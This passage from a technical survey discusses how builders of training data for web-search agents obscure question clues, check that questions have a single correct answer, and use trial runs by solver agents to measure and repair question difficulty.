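DeepResearch-9K also makes the opposite mistake in one example at its middle level, where it suggests replacing a name with "the mathematician who won the first Fields Medal". Lars Ahlfors and Jesse Douglas received the first Fields Medals in 1936, so the description sounds precise but fits both.

Deng and colleagues' second repair fixes a question so vague that an unrelated person also fitted its description. The task was to identify a politician who died 61 years after the year of their birth, had received several threats, and had served as a minister for economic and communications matters. The politician had served in "a region" and belonged to a party with headquarters in "a certain European capital". That party was the junior coalition partner of another party, founded in "a certain year".

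In the revised version, the capital belongs to "a federal republic in Central Europe", the senior coalition party dates from the mid-twentieth century, and the region is a federated state. The first change narrows the candidates from more than forty capitals to Berlin, Vienna and perhaps Bern, without naming any of them.

The new founding date also makes another clue more useful. The question mentions a second politician who worked as a lawyer until 50 years after the senior party was founded. When the founding year could be anything, this clue connected two unknown dates and excluded almost nobody. Now it means that the second politician stopped practising law around 2000. A builder who blurs each value separately can easily miss this kind of dependence, because two clues that seem reasonable on their own may barely narrow the search together.

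In *QuarkMedSearch* (2026), a project on medical search, a model reviews its own rewrite after every round. The model checks whether the new descriptions are natural and accurate, whether any explicit names remain, and whether the answer is still unique. Before replacing a name, it also searches for the background information it needs to write an accurate description.

### Filtering candidates or exploring

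Even a well-obfuscated question reveals a lot about its answer. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Demystifying Deep Search* that questions with many clues mostly test whether an agent can filter candidates, and give it little chance to work out for itself which connections matter. They distinguish three kinds of question, using an Australian football family as an example.

| Kind | Example | What the question gives away |
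|---|---|---|
| Path-hinting | Who is the husband of the stepmother of the brother of Kane Cornes? | Every step, in order |
| Specification-hinting | Which former footballer on radio station 5AA is at least 20 years older than his wife, a Labor candidate in 2007? | A set of facts that together identify the answer |
| Hint-free | Who is the father of Kane Cornes? | Only the starting point and what to find |

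The answer to all three is Graham Cornes. HotpotQA's questions are mostly path-hinting, while BrowseComp's are specification-hinting. Obfuscation makes the facts in a specification-hinting question vaguer, but together they must still identify the answer.

On the open web, the hint-free question is the easiest of the three, because one query finds the father. Song and colleagues therefore changed the documents as well as the wording. Their test, WebDetective, runs on a modified copy of Wikipedia in which an agent can discover each entity in a chain only by visiting the page of the one before it:

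vᵢ is discoverable ⇔ the agent visits the page of vᵢ₋₁

Here v₀ is the starting entity and vₙ is the answer. In the example, the agent has to go from Kane Cornes to his brother Chad, then to Chad's stepmother Nicole, and finally to her husband Graham.

To build the test, Song and colleagues took simple questions about Wikipedia pages, blocked the direct link to the answer, and searched for the shortest other path through Wikipedia's links. A question survived only if a language model failed without the evidence, succeeded with all of it, and failed whenever they removed any single piece. People then reviewed about 450 surviving questions and kept 200. More than half of these take two steps, and 14% take four or more.

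On WebDetective, the best of 25 models available in 2025 was OpenAI's o3-Pro, which answered 56.0% of questions correctly. OpenAI's o3 answered 53.5% and GPT-5 answered 50.5%, but Tongyi DeepResearch, an open agent that Alibaba trained specifically for this kind of work, answered only 18.5%. On BrowseComp, the published scores for Tongyi DeepResearch and o3 were much closer, at 43.4% and 50.9%. We would expect this pattern if Tongyi DeepResearch had learned to handle clues better than it had learned to explore without them. But o3 is a different model with different training, and WebDetective limited every model to 32,000 tokens of context, which may have hurt an agent designed for long searches.

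Another measurement by Song and colleagues further weakens the interpretation. They checked whether each model had all the facts it needed, either from pages it had visited or from memory. GPT-5 had them for 79% of the questions and Tongyi DeepResearch for 53.5%, but each model answered far fewer correctly. Many failures therefore came from not putting the facts together, rather than from not finding them. Song and colleagues also didn't train any model on hint-free questions, so their results can't show that such training would produce a better explorer.

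The criticism is most convincing for the end of a search, when the agent has a list of candidates and only has to check them against the clues. Earlier on, a multi-constraint question with no names also requires some exploration, because the agent has to find the candidates itself and decide which clue to start from. But agents rarely learn from such questions how to judge which facts are relevant, since the question writer has already chosen them. Hint-free questions could provide that practice, but only if the builders also control the documents.

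### Riddles and real requests

Du and colleagues say that obfuscation simulates realistic ambiguity in users' questions, which is plausible for some vague clues. A person who half remembers a film may know only that it came out in the 1980s and that the plot involved a scam. But someone who knows that the digits of a film's running time sum to a multiple of 5 probably remembers the running time too. Unlike users, who are vague because they don't know something, a question writer deliberately obscures facts it knows. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that questions as hard as BrowseComp's are rare in ordinary use, but defend them as practice for agents meant to outperform people.

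The form of the answer may matter more than the obfuscated wording of the question. Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue in *QUEST* that training on questions with one short answer doesn't prepare an agent for the wider range of research tasks. Many requests call for comparing several sources, collecting a long list or writing a report with citations. An outcome reward also gives no partial credit for a report that covers most of what the user needed.

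Each of QUEST's training tasks instead comes with a rubric tree, which divides the task into criteria that a program or another model can score separately. Xie and colleagues applied their method to Qwen3-30B-A3B and compared the resulting agent with Tongyi DeepResearch, which is based on the same model.

| Test | What it requires | Tongyi DeepResearch | QUEST-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | One hard-to-find fact | 43.4 | 37.0 |
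| Humanity's Last Exam | Short answers to expert questions | 32.9 | 24.6 |
| WideSearch | Collecting many items | 37.3 | 54.2 |
| Mind2Web 2 | Meeting several conditions, with citations | 16.7 | 28.6 |
| DeepResearch Bench | A written report | 40.5 | 45.3 |

Tongyi DeepResearch, which was trained on synthetic single-answer questions, did better on the tests with short answers, and QUEST-30B did better on the broader tasks. This fits the argument, but the two agents also differ in how they manage long contexts and in much of the rest of their training. QUEST used Tongyi DeepResearch to produce the recorded attempts that its own agent learned from. For the tasks with checkable answers, it kept only attempts with a perfect score, some of them after a retry with feedback. An agent trained on single-answer questions could therefore complete at least some of the broader tasks.

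There is also evidence that the skills transfer. FORT's training questions each have a single answer, yet training on them raised a 35-billion-parameter model's score on WideSearch, where agents must collect many items, from 62.3 to 74.1. Two smaller models gained about five points each. Part of the improvement may come from the teacher, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which scores 79.1 on WideSearch. Even so, the agents learned something useful for collecting many items by training on recordings of the teacher looking for one.

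Training on hard questions doesn't seem to keep an agent from doing well on easy ones either. On 200 simple factual questions, WebSailor did better than every other method its builders tested. It sometimes made several tool calls where one seemed enough, but Li and colleagues found that in many such cases it was checking its first answer against other sources.

The kind of answer an agent has to write during training may matter as much as the question. *SearchSwarm* (2026) used only short-answer questions but required a full explanation with citations for each answer, which it credits with helping the agent write the long, organised responses that open-ended tasks need. Some skills also transfer from long answers to short ones. In *DR Tulu* (2025), reinforcement learning on long-form tasks alone raised the average score on three short-answer tests by 3.3 points. However, DR Tulu scored only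 1.6 when Xie and colleagues tried it on Mind2Web 2.

A builder can combine more than one kind of question. *Sage-A1.5* (2026) repeats the complaint that short-answer datasets give little practice in broad exploration, but it kept short-answer questions in the training mix and added open-ended ones, each with its own scoring criteria.

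## How can a builder tell that a question has only one answer?

If a question's clues also fit someone other than the recorded answer, an agent can find that person, confirm every clue, and still receive no reward. This happens more often when the clues are vaguer.

### When training punishes a good search

Suppose the question about the botanist who named a moss after her brother also fits a second botanist, whom the question writer never came across. A model attempts the question eight times. One attempt gives the botanist in the answer key, four give the second botanist after careful searching, and three find neither. Only one answer matches the key, so the mean reward is 0.125. The table compares the resulting advantages with those from a key that accepts both women.

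| Rollouts | Key with one botanist | Key with both |
|---|---|---|
| One that finds the recorded botanist | +2.65 | +0.77 |
| Four that find the other botanist | −0.38 | +0.77 |
| Three that fail | −0.38 | −1.29 |

When the answer key lists only one name, training discourages the four good searches exactly as much as the three failures. It strongly reinforces whatever distinguished the matching attempt, which may be only the order in which it opened two pages.

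The builder can't tell from the rewards whether a question has only one answer. If the model matches the reference answer once in eight attempts, the normalized rewards are +2.65 for the match and −0.38 for each of the other attempts, whether or not the question has other correct answers. A filter that keeps questions the model solves only occasionally will keep both sound questions and questions with several correct answers.

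A more lenient comparison of answers doesn't help either. In *LiteResearcher*, Qu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small agent on a local collection of web pages and had a language model judge whether each answer meant the same as the recorded one. Such a judge accepts different wording but still marks an answer wrong if it names a different botanist.

A question with several correct answers does less harm in supervised fine-tuning. Builders usually keep only the recordings that end with the key's answer, so they would lose four good recordings and keep a fifth good one. A wrong answer key does more damage, because the recordings that match it contain a mistake for the model to imitate.

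### How many people fit the clues?

A rough calculation shows how easily a second answer appears. Let N be the number of candidates and let each clue keep a fraction p of them. If the clues are independent, the expected number of rivals, meaning candidates other than the recorded answer that fit every clue, is

λ = (N − 1) × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

and the chance that there are none is about e^(−λ).

If a builder writes four clues from the life of one botanist among 200,000, and the clues fit 1 in 50, 1 in 20, 1 in 10 and 1 in 20 botanists, then together they fit 1 in 200,000. The recorded botanist is certain to fit, because the clues came from her life. Each of the other 199,999 has a 1 in 200,000 chance of fitting too, so the builder should expect about one rival, and the chance of having none is only about 37%.

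If the builder then loosens the last clue so that half the candidates fit it instead of 1 in 20, the expected number of rival answers rises to ten, and the chance that the question still has only one answer falls to about 1 in 22,000.

To make a single answer 95% likely, the builder has to reduce the expected number of rival answers to about 0.05. That takes four clues that each keep 1 in 50 candidates, seven that each keep 1 in 10, or twenty-two that each keep half. Weak clues protect a question against single-clue selectivity, but a question made only of weak clues needs many of them, and every extra clue is another fact that may be wrong.

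Real clues are not independent, however. Perhaps 1 in 10 botanists published in German, but 8 in 10 of those who worked in Vienna did. If a question already mentions Vienna, the calculation would overstate the value of the German clue by a factor of eight. Similarly, a sister who was also a botanist could match several clues at once, because she would probably have grown up in the same port town and might have taught at the same school. Dependence can also have the opposite effect, since two facts that rarely go together exclude more people than the calculation predicts. But a question writer who takes several ordinary facts from one life will often pick facts that go together, so the true number of rivals is probably higher than calculated more often than lower. The fractions are also guesses, because nobody has a complete list of botanists and their brothers.

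Some builders' instructions make the problem worse. *Synthesizing Agentic Data for Web Agents with Progressive Difficulty Enhancement Mechanisms* (Pandit, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes ProgSearch, a dataset built partly by choosing a rare entity as the answer and having a model write questions about it. The prompt for the first draft forbids years, decades, places, organisations and exact numbers. It permits phrases such as "from a warm region" and "made contributions", but requires exactly one correct answer. Such phrases exclude so few people that a question built from them would have to be very long to have only one answer.

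The model then rewrites the question, removing the clues that a search agent relied on, until the agent no longer gives the recorded answer. Introducing a second valid answer is one of the easiest ways to make an agent miss the recorded one. Suppose 10% of drafts have a second answer, and the agent misses the recorded answer on 90% of those but only 30% of the rest. Then 25% of the drafts it misses have a second answer. Pandit and colleagues recognised this risk in their method and added a filter for such questions.

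### Testing the recorded answer

The most common check takes the recorded answer and tests it against each clue. In the notation of answer sets, this establishes that

y* ∈ Ans(C)

while the builder needs to know that

Ans(C) = {y*}

A question about a botanist has only one answer if the botanist recorded as the answer fits all the clues and nobody else does. For questions in the style of BrowseComp, a builder can easily confirm that the recorded botanist fits, but ruling out other answers would require checking everybody else.

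Testing each clue is still worthwhile, because many answer keys contain errors. Deng and colleagues list several ways a program can attach a fact to the wrong thing. The abbreviation IIS may refer to a research institute or Microsoft software. A page about a bureau's director may describe the previous director, and a fact about a television series may not be true of its third season.

Thakur, Chen and colleagues (2026) relied mainly on checks of this kind for *ORBIT*, a set of about 20,000 training questions that they produced without paying for any search or model service.

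1. The model DeepSeek-V3.1, with web search switched on, wrote 44,100 questions with short answers.
2. The same model received each question together with its answer, searched again, and checked whether the answer satisfied every part of the question, citing pages as evidence. A smaller model read these reports and removed pairs without enough support, which left 27,100.
3. Two models from other developers worked from the text of the cited pages. The smaller one went first, and the larger one tried the pairs on which the first model's answer didn't match the key. This left 19,790.
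4. Thakur and colleagues looked at 400 to 500 of the rejected pairs themselves and restored 210.

The third stage was meant to stop DeepSeek from approving its own mistakes. But according to the published description, the judging models also received the recorded answer, so their agreement is less informative than if they had reached that answer without seeing it. The cited pages also came from a search for evidence about the recorded answer, so they would seldom mention other possible answers.

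None of these stages checks whether the question has another answer. The question that fits two botanists would pass them all, because every clue is true of the botanist recorded as the answer and the pages about her confirm it.

Some of ORBIT's questions hardly need such a search. One asks for the running time of a 2017 animated film set inside a smartphone's messaging app, then describes its director, main character, studio and a member of its cast. A second film is unlikely to fit because the first clue already identifies *The Emoji Movie*, but that clue also lets an agent ignore the rest of the description. A builder can be most confident of a single answer when the question contains a revealing clue that makes it easy.

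Qu and colleagues designed a procedure to prevent shortcuts, but it also offers another way to test the recorded answer. After writing a question from a web page, they delete that page from the agent's collection. If an agent still reaches the recorded answer, another page probably supports it, unless the agent remembered or guessed it. This guards against an error that appears on only one page, but not against a different answer that also fits the question.

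### Looking for rivals

The easiest way to look for ambiguity is to have a model read the question. Qu and colleagues use a prompt with seven conditions that a question must meet, including making sense without further context, having only one interpretation, and asking for a specific fact such as a name or date. The model sees only the question and its answer and doesn't search. One of the prompt's examples of a bad question asks for "one of the main" German fighter aircraft that a Swedish fighter faced in the 1940s, which allows several answers. A prompt of this kind can't detect the second botanist who fits the botanist question, because nothing in the question's wording suggests that she exists.

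*MTA-Agent* (2026), a paper on agents that use images as well as text, describes a similar check. GPT-5.1 also receives text from the source page and assesses whether the answer is unique. That page is again about the recorded answer, so it is unlikely to mention another correct answer. The builders then add a short description to each answer that passes, such as "Birmingham, city in Alabama", which at least prevents confusion with the English city.

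A search agent can do better, because it may find a rival answer while trying to solve the question. In the ProgSearch filter, an agent attempts the question. If its answer differs from the key, a language model reads everything the agent's tools returned and judges, by majority vote over several runs, whether that material reasonably supports the different answer. If it does, Pandit and colleagues discard the question. They note that such questions risk unfairly penalising agents whose evidence supports another answer, as happened to the four good searches above.

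This filter can only test a rival answer that the agent has found. If each attempt has a 10% chance of ending with the rival, eight attempts will all miss it 43% of the time. Agents also have little reason to keep searching once a candidate fits. Qu and colleagues show an attempt at a BrowseComp question in which their agent rejected more than twenty authors, found one who matched all six clues, confirmed each clue and answered. The agent searched well, but its search would not have revealed a second author who matched.

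The filter may also reject sound questions. An agent that stops after confirming five of seven clues will have plenty of evidence for its answer, and the judging model may accept that answer even though the other two clues rule it out.

Several attempts at a question give a builder more evidence than one. *REDSearcher* describes a filter that removes questions for which a strong agent finds plausible alternative answers, but notes that this does not formally guarantee uniqueness. Four attempts that all name the same botanist, but not the one in the answer key, suggest that the question has a second valid answer or that the key is wrong, whereas five attempts that name five different people suggest that the question is merely hard. But repeated attempts by one model with one search engine are far from independent. They may all find whichever botanist has the longer biography, so even perfect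 agreement with the key may only mean that the botanist it names is easier to find.

*Marco DeepResearch* (2026) goes further by searching specifically for counterexamples, meaning entities that satisfy all the current clues but are not the intended answer. Three roles, called Generator, Attacker and Analyzer, work on the clues in rounds. This is much closer to what a builder needs than waiting for a rival answer to turn up. A failed search still doesn't prove that no rival exists, but it is stronger evidence the harder the model searched.

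The order of the steps matters too. In Marco DeepResearch, the builders turn the clues into a question and obscure key entities after the rounds have finished. If a new description is vaguer than the name it replaces, it could allow another answer that the earlier clues had ruled out.

The same difficulty arises in questions with several levels. *Glasseek* (2026) requires the clues closest to the answer to identify it jointly, but the clues further out don't each have to identify the thing they describe. For example, the inner clues might be that a botanist taught at a particular school and wrote for a particular journal, and only one person did both. If the final question describes the school and the journal without naming them, and each description fits three possibilities, there are nine combinations of school and journal. A botanist who matches any of the other eight is a rival answer.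 *Glasseek* expects all the clues together to leave one answer, and an agent does have to use clues from one branch to settle another. But checking only the inner clues would not establish that the finished question has one answer.

### What human checkers found

Deng and colleagues measured how often their questions failed. Three annotators with graduate-level research training examined 50 questions from each of three groups: questions that had needed no changes, drafts that a search agent had solved too easily, and drafts that it had failed to solve. Deng and colleagues had repaired the drafts in the last two groups, and the annotators judged the original and repaired versions without knowing which was which. The annotators also had each question's recorded answer and supporting evidence.

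| Group | Version | Only one answer | Recorded answer correct | Wording unambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted unchanged | Final | 94% | 96% | 92% |
| Too easy at first | Before repair | 96% | 98% | 98% |
| Too easy at first | After repair | 92% | 94% | 92% |
| Unsolved at first | Before repair | 72% | 88% | 74% |
| Unsolved at first | After repair | 90% | 94% | 88% |

Repair raised the number of unsolved drafts with a single answer from 36 to 45 out of 50. Among the easy drafts, the number fell from 48 to 46. That drop could be chance, but one would expect a drop because repairing an easy question mostly means making its clues vaguer.

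These figures are probably somewhat generous. Annotators who find a second answer can be fairly sure the question is faulty, but those who find none may not have looked in the right place. The sample is also small, so with 47 sound questions out of 50, the true rate for questions like these could plausibly be from about 84% to 98%.

The third group contains only drafts that the agent could solve after the repair, about 40% of those it had failed at first. The audit didn't cover the other 60%, which may well have contained more faults. Faults in those drafts matter less for the finished dataset, because Deng and colleagues train only on successful attempts.

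### Discarding what no agent can solve

Most builders discard unsolved questions instead of repairing them. Under the usual rule, which *SearchArt* (2026) describes, a strong agent attempts each question N times. The builders keep the question only if at least one answer matches the key, because without a match they can't establish that the question is solvable or that the evidence supports its answer.

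The rule removes many questions with wrong keys, because an agent is unlikely to reach the key's incorrect answer by searching. It is much less effective at removing questions that have a second correct answer. On the question with two botanists, the agent matched the key in one of eight attempts. At that rate, the chance of at least one match in another eight attempts is 66%. For a sound question that the agent solves only 5% of the time, the chance is 34%. The builder is therefore about twice as likely to keep the faulty question as the hard one.

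Xu and colleagues give a rough idea of how many sound questions the rule discards. Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled both the drafts that proved too easy and the 29% of all drafts that went unsolved in four attempts. The last column applies the shares to 1,000 drafts, of which 290 would be unsolved.

| Cause | Share of unsolved drafts | Per 1,000 drafts |
|---|---|---|
| The agent failed to retrieve the evidence | 54% | 157 |
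| The agent made another error | 20% | 58 |
| The question writer made an error, such as inventing a step | 19% | 55 |
| The question was ambiguous | 7% | 20 |

If the labels are right, discarding all 290 questions removes 75 faulty ones and 215 sound ones. Those 215 are some of the hardest, so they are valuable for training a stronger agent. Xu and colleagues still discarded their unsolved questions, but suggest that future work could try to verify them.

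These labels need the same caution as the earlier ones, since the model was judging its own work. It might easily have labeled a case a retrieval failure when the agent had found another valid answer. The 7% also excludes ambiguous questions for which the agent matched the answer key at least once in four attempts. Deng and colleagues' annotators found more than one answer in 28% of the unsolved drafts they examined. Heavier blurring and the use of people instead of a model may each explain part of that difference.

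Even so, 72% of those drafts had a single answer, which supports the view that many unsolved questions are sound. ORBIT's builders restored 210 of the 400 to 500 rejected pairs they examined, or roughly half, although they may have started with the most promising ones. People who had 30 minutes for each REDSearcher question solved only 47%, while checkers had judged at least 85% sound. If the two samples were comparable, well over a third of the questions were sound but people could not solve them in that time.

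A stronger agent would let the builder keep some of the hard questions, but it costs more to run, and the training set would still be limited to questions that agent can solve. A builder can instead find out why an attempt failed before deciding what to do with the question.

### Answers that change

A question can also gain a second answer after it has passed every check. "Who is the mayor of Port Amsel?" has one answer today but may have another after the next election. If the mayor changes, the agent finds the new name on a current page, and the reward program marks it wrong because the answer key is out of date.

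Qu and colleagues' prompt rejects words such as "latest" and "currently" because they make the answer depend on when the question is asked. One rejected example asks for the tennis player Frances Tiafoe's current record in tour-level finals, which changes whenever he plays another. The acceptable version asks for his record after he lost the final of a 2025 tournament in Houston, and the answer is three wins and seven losses. MTA-Agent's prompt also asks whether the answer is stable over time.

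*DeepSearchQA* (2026), a test with 900 expert-written prompts, ties each prompt to a date or a fixed source, for instance "According to the 2020 Census". Some prompts ask for every item matching a description, and the test records the whole set as the answer. An agent is then no longer penalized for finding a different valid item, but the builder has to be sure that the set is complete, which is just as hard as being sure that there is no second answer.

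In a training question, the phrase "According to the 2020 Census" reveals which document to open first. If the builder blurs it to "according to an official count in the early 2020s", the agent has more to work out, but the question could have more than one answer if the town published several counts in those years, each with a different total.

Training on a fixed collection of documents avoids part of this problem. Xu and colleagues used a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, and Qu and colleagues used a stored collection of about 32 million pages. The agent can't retrieve a page about the new mayor if the collection ends before the election. But it may have learned the new mayor's name in earlier training, and if the question has no date, it has no reason to answer with the old mayor's name instead.

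## What does a trial run by a search agent reveal about a question?

A question, or the graph behind it, shows how many steps its writer planned, but the number an agent needs also depends on the documents and the search engine. A builder can only find that number by having an agent attempt the question. Many of the filters described so far run such an agent, or solver, but use only its final answer. The record of the attempt also contains every query, every result and the moment at which the answer appeared.

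### Writing to a target number of searches

Xu and colleagues built their method, SAGE, around the difference between planned and actual steps. It uses two agents, both based on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

1. The generator receives a random Wikipedia passage and a target of S searches, between three and seven. It searches for related facts and writes a question with a short answer.
2. The solver attempts the question four times, with at most 20 searches per attempt.
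3. If at least one attempt reaches the recorded answer, the program counts the question as correct. It takes the number of searches in the shortest correct attempt, S*, as the question's difficulty.
4. If S* is at least S, the question is finished. Otherwise, the generator receives its own record and one of the solver's, and revises the question, the answer or both. The solver's record is the shortest correct attempt or, if all four failed, a random one.
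5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat for up to three rounds of feedback. The program then discards any question that the solver never answered correctly.

Using the shortest attempt fits the idea that the easiest route to the answer determines a question's difficulty. But S* covers only the routes the solver took, so an easier one may exist.

One first draft asked for the date Sir Frank Whittle was knighted. The revised question asks when a certain figure retired from the military, and identifies him only by his heritage centre, which is in the museum next to the former Electric Railway Museum. The solver now has to find the museum and then Whittle before it can look for the date.

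Another revision looks less useful. The draft asked when an actor who sang in a 1944 film had died, and the new version adds that he was born in Gujranwala. If the draft already identified the actor, the extra clue can't lengthen the shortest route to the answer. It helps only if the draft was ambiguous, for example because several actors sang in the film.

Xu and colleagues tested whether the records helped by comparing feedback with resampling, in which the generator discards a failed draft and writes a new one. The table shows the share of questions that were both correct and hard enough.

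| Stage | Resampling | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | 18% | 18% |
| After one more round | 27% | 31% |
| After two | 38% | 42% |
| After three | 47% | 50% |

After three rounds, feedback beats resampling by only three percentage points. Most of the improvement over the first drafts comes from testing questions and trying again, which both methods do. In the first extra round, feedback fixed about 16% of the failed drafts and resampling about 11%. By the third, each fixed about one in seven of the remaining failures.

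Feedback was more useful for questions with a higher target. Revising a question may also take less computation than drafting a new one, because a new draft requires new searches, while the revision prompt restricts the generator to facts from documents that the two agents have already retrieved.

Simply giving the generator a target raised the average number of searches its questions took from 3.2 to only 3.3, and the share of questions that were correct fell from 84% to 71%.

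The measure of difficulty also makes a question look harder when the solver rarely answers it correctly, even if correct attempts take just as many searches. Suppose each correct attempt is equally likely to take three or six searches, and a question passes if its shortest correct attempt takes at least five. If all four attempts succeed, the question passes only 1 time in 16, because every attempt must take six searches. If only one attempt succeeds, the question passes half the time.

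Some builders score a question by how unreliably a solver answers it. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) describes a benchmark in which a research agent tries to improve a program that writes questions. The benchmark gives higher scores to questions that a solver can answer, but not reliably on the first attempt. This method avoids counting steps, but it can also give a high score to a question that has two valid answers or one whose answer the solver only occasionally remembers.

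### Three measurements from one attempt

Deng and colleagues take three measurements from each successful attempt:

- **Retrieval calls** are the searches and other lookups that the agent makes. If it makes several in one round, each counts separately.
- **Answer hit time** is the first round in which the correct answer appears, with anything before the first retrieval counted as round 0.
- **The answer-before-evidence indicator** is 1 if the model names the correct answer before it appears in any result, and 0 otherwise. Its average over successful attempts is the answer-before-evidence rate.

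In symbols, for an attempt τ,

T_hit(τ) = min{T_tool(τ), T_model(τ)}

where T_tool is the first round in which the results contain the answer and T_model is the first round in which the model's text does.

Suppose an agent working on the botanist question makes two searches in round 1 and one in round 2, which finds a page with her name. It then makes nine more searches to check her school and her papers. The attempt has 12 retrieval calls, a hit time of 2 and an indicator of 0. If the agent had written her name in its plan before searching, the hit time would be 0 and the indicator 1, but it might still have made 12 calls.

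The number of calls can be misleading by itself. DeepSeek-V4-Pro made 50.2 calls on OpenSeeker's questions, but its hit time, when the answer first appeared, was only 2.5 rounds. Unless the agent made ten or more calls in each of its early rounds, most of the calls came after the answer had appeared. In 20.0% of successful attempts, the model also named the answer before finding it.

Those later calls may be useful, since an agent also has to learn to check an answer, but they may equally be detours or repeated searches. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) examined six agents and found that neither the number of searches nor the amount of text they used predicted accuracy. The more accurate agents tended to use less of both, and agents often continued long after they had stopped finding new evidence.

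Some builders still rely on the number of tool calls to measure difficulty. *QuarkMedSearch* used it to show that its medical questions were about as hard as BrowseComp's. Among questions that Tongyi DeepResearch had solved at least once, the agent averaged 27.2 calls on the medical set and 32.3 on BrowseComp. The attempts were similar in length, but the answers could have appeared much earlier in one set than in the other.

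Hit time has its own weaknesses. If the botanist's name is one of 300 on a list that the agent retrieves in round 2, the hit time is 2, even though the agent has no reason to choose her yet. An answer such as "1951" can also turn up by chance on an unrelated page.

Deng and colleagues compared hit time with the length of the longest chain of dependent searches before the answer appeared. GPT-5.5 identified these chains in 200 successful attempts at FORT questions and 200 at questions from other open datasets. The rank correlations were 0.36 for FORT and 0.31 for the other datasets, so later answers tended to follow longer chains, but only loosely. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because a chain can't continue past the round in which the answer appears.

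The evidence for the answer-before-evidence indicator is stronger. Three annotators read 200 attempts, half with an indicator of 1 and half with 0, without knowing which was which. In 89% of the first group and 3% of the second, they confirmed that the model had proposed the answer before finding evidence.

If those error rates hold for every dataset, the indicator is fairly accurate for high rates but underestimates very low ones. A measured rate of 31.9% would correspond to a true rate of about 30%, while a measured 2.1% would correspond to nearly 5%. The indicator also counts only answers that the model writes down, so it misses cases where an unstated guess shapes the model's queries.

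### Seven datasets under one solver

The table adds the answer-before-evidence rate to the earlier comparison of datasets, along with two more question sets, DeepResearch-9K and the public MiroVerse-Voyager. The solver is again Qwen3.5-397B, with 200 questions from each dataset.

| Dataset | Successful attempts | Retrieval calls | Answer hit time | Answer-before-evidence rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
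| InfoSeek | 195 | 20.6 | 5.7 | 2.1% |
| MiroVerse-Voyager | 198 | 30.6 | 5.9 | 5.6% |
| DeepDive | 188 | 47.7 | 15.5 | 7.4% |
| DeepResearch-9K | 99 | 47.8 | 3.4 | 27.3% |
| OpenSeeker | 135 | 84.7 | 9.3 | 31.9% |
| REDSearcher | 119 | 92.1 | 18.7 | 11.8% |
| FORT | 121 | 141.0 | 46.9 | 10.7% |

DeepDive and DeepResearch-9K show most clearly why the number of calls isn't enough. They average almost the same number, but the answer appeared more than four times as late in DeepDive.

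Averages can also hide large differences between attempts. *PrimeSeeker* (2026) plotted the lengths of recorded attempts from several datasets and found that most of DeepResearch-9K's were very short, with a small cluster near the maximum number of tool calls. A few attempts that reach the maximum can raise the average considerably. *PrimeSeeker* also counts repeated searches and page visits within each attempt, which helps distinguish long searches from repetitive ones.

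FORT has the most calls and the latest answers, as it also did when DeepSeek-V4-Pro was the solver. However, its answer-before-evidence rate is about the same as REDSearcher's (13 of 121 attempts versus 14 of 119), and the difference could easily be chance.

InfoSeek has the lowest rate, although its questions are among the easiest. This may be because a model has fewer rounds in which to guess the answer when the evidence appears early. If a model had a 1% chance of guessing correctly in each round, it would guess the answer before seeing the evidence about 5% of the time if the evidence took five rounds to appear, and about 37% of the time if it took 46. A low rate is therefore more impressive when the evidence appears late, so FORT's 10.7% probably compares better with InfoSeek's 2.1% than the raw figures suggest.

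### Repairing drafts

Deng and colleagues also use trial runs to decide which drafts to revise. If the solver answers a draft correctly in fewer than 30 retrieval calls, they treat it as prone to shortcuts. The revision depends on what happened in the attempt:

- If one page supported several clues, they replace some of that evidence.
- If one clue gave the answer away, they remove it.
- If the agent searched for a name or value from the question, they hide it or make it vaguer.
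- If the agent named the answer before finding it, they change the starting entity or the path of evidence.

When the solver fails to answer a draft, they instead narrow descriptions that are too vague and restore missing clues. The film and politician questions in the discussion of obfuscation are examples of the two kinds of repair. They revise each draft at most once, and the solver then tries it again under the same conditions.

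Revising the drafts fixed 70% of those prone to shortcuts and made 40% of the unsolved ones solvable. Some of the improvement may come from running the solver again. An agent that solves a question in 30% of its attempts will usually fail the first time, but it still has a 30% chance of solving the unchanged question on the second. The number of calls also varies between attempts, so some drafts that took fewer than 30 calls would take more on a second try. Running the solver twice on unchanged drafts would show how much of the improvement the revisions caused.

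The revisions did change the questions, though. In the audit described earlier, annotators who didn't know which version they were reading found a single answer more often in the repaired versions of unsolved drafts than in the originals.

The threshold of 30 calls is harder to defend because it relies on the measure that Deng and colleagues show to be misleading. A draft question would pass if its answer appeared in round 2 and the agent then made 40 calls to check it. The average OpenSeeker question, at 50.2 calls, would also pass. Adding a threshold based on hit time would catch more of these drafts. Falling below the existing threshold also only triggers revision, so a question that still takes fewer than 30 calls can remain in the final dataset.

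*SearchArt* sorts questions by how often agents solve them in trial runs, then gives the hard ones to the question writer as examples for the next batch. This doesn't require diagnosing individual questions, but the writer may copy whatever made the examples hard, including vagueness.

### What each precaution contributes

Trial runs can also show which parts of a method make questions harder. Deng and colleagues left out one part of FORT at a time and tested 3,000 questions from each version.

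| Version | Accuracy | Retrieval calls | Answer hit time | Answer-before-evidence rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 64.2% | 92.3 | 16.1 | 12.7% |
| Without blurring exact values | 78.8% | 72.7 | 9.3 | 14.8% |
| Without the preference for long-tail entities | 72.0% | 76.4 | 13.0 | 15.3% |
| Without derived facts | 67.3% | 78.6 | 14.2 | 13.7% |

The full method has fewer calls and an earlier hit time here than in the comparison of datasets, so figures from the two tables shouldn't be combined. Within this table, blurring has the largest effect on accuracy, calls and hit time. Ambiguity may explain some of the lower accuracy, but it explains the later hit time less convincingly, because hit time is calculated only from questions the agent solved.

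Derived facts, by contrast, add nearly 14 calls per successful attempt but lower accuracy by only about three points. Builders would want this effect, because the agent has to look up more facts but can still usually find the answer.

Leaving out the preference for long-tail entities raises the answer-before-evidence rate more than any other change, but only by 2.6 percentage points. Even with the full method, the model names the answer before finding the evidence in about one in eight successful attempts, so choosing long-tail entities doesn't replace a closed-book filter.

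Removing one part at a time can also make each part seem less important than it is. If blurring a date and choosing an obscure person both block the same shortcut, removing either one changes little because the other still blocks it.

### Checking with a weak search engine

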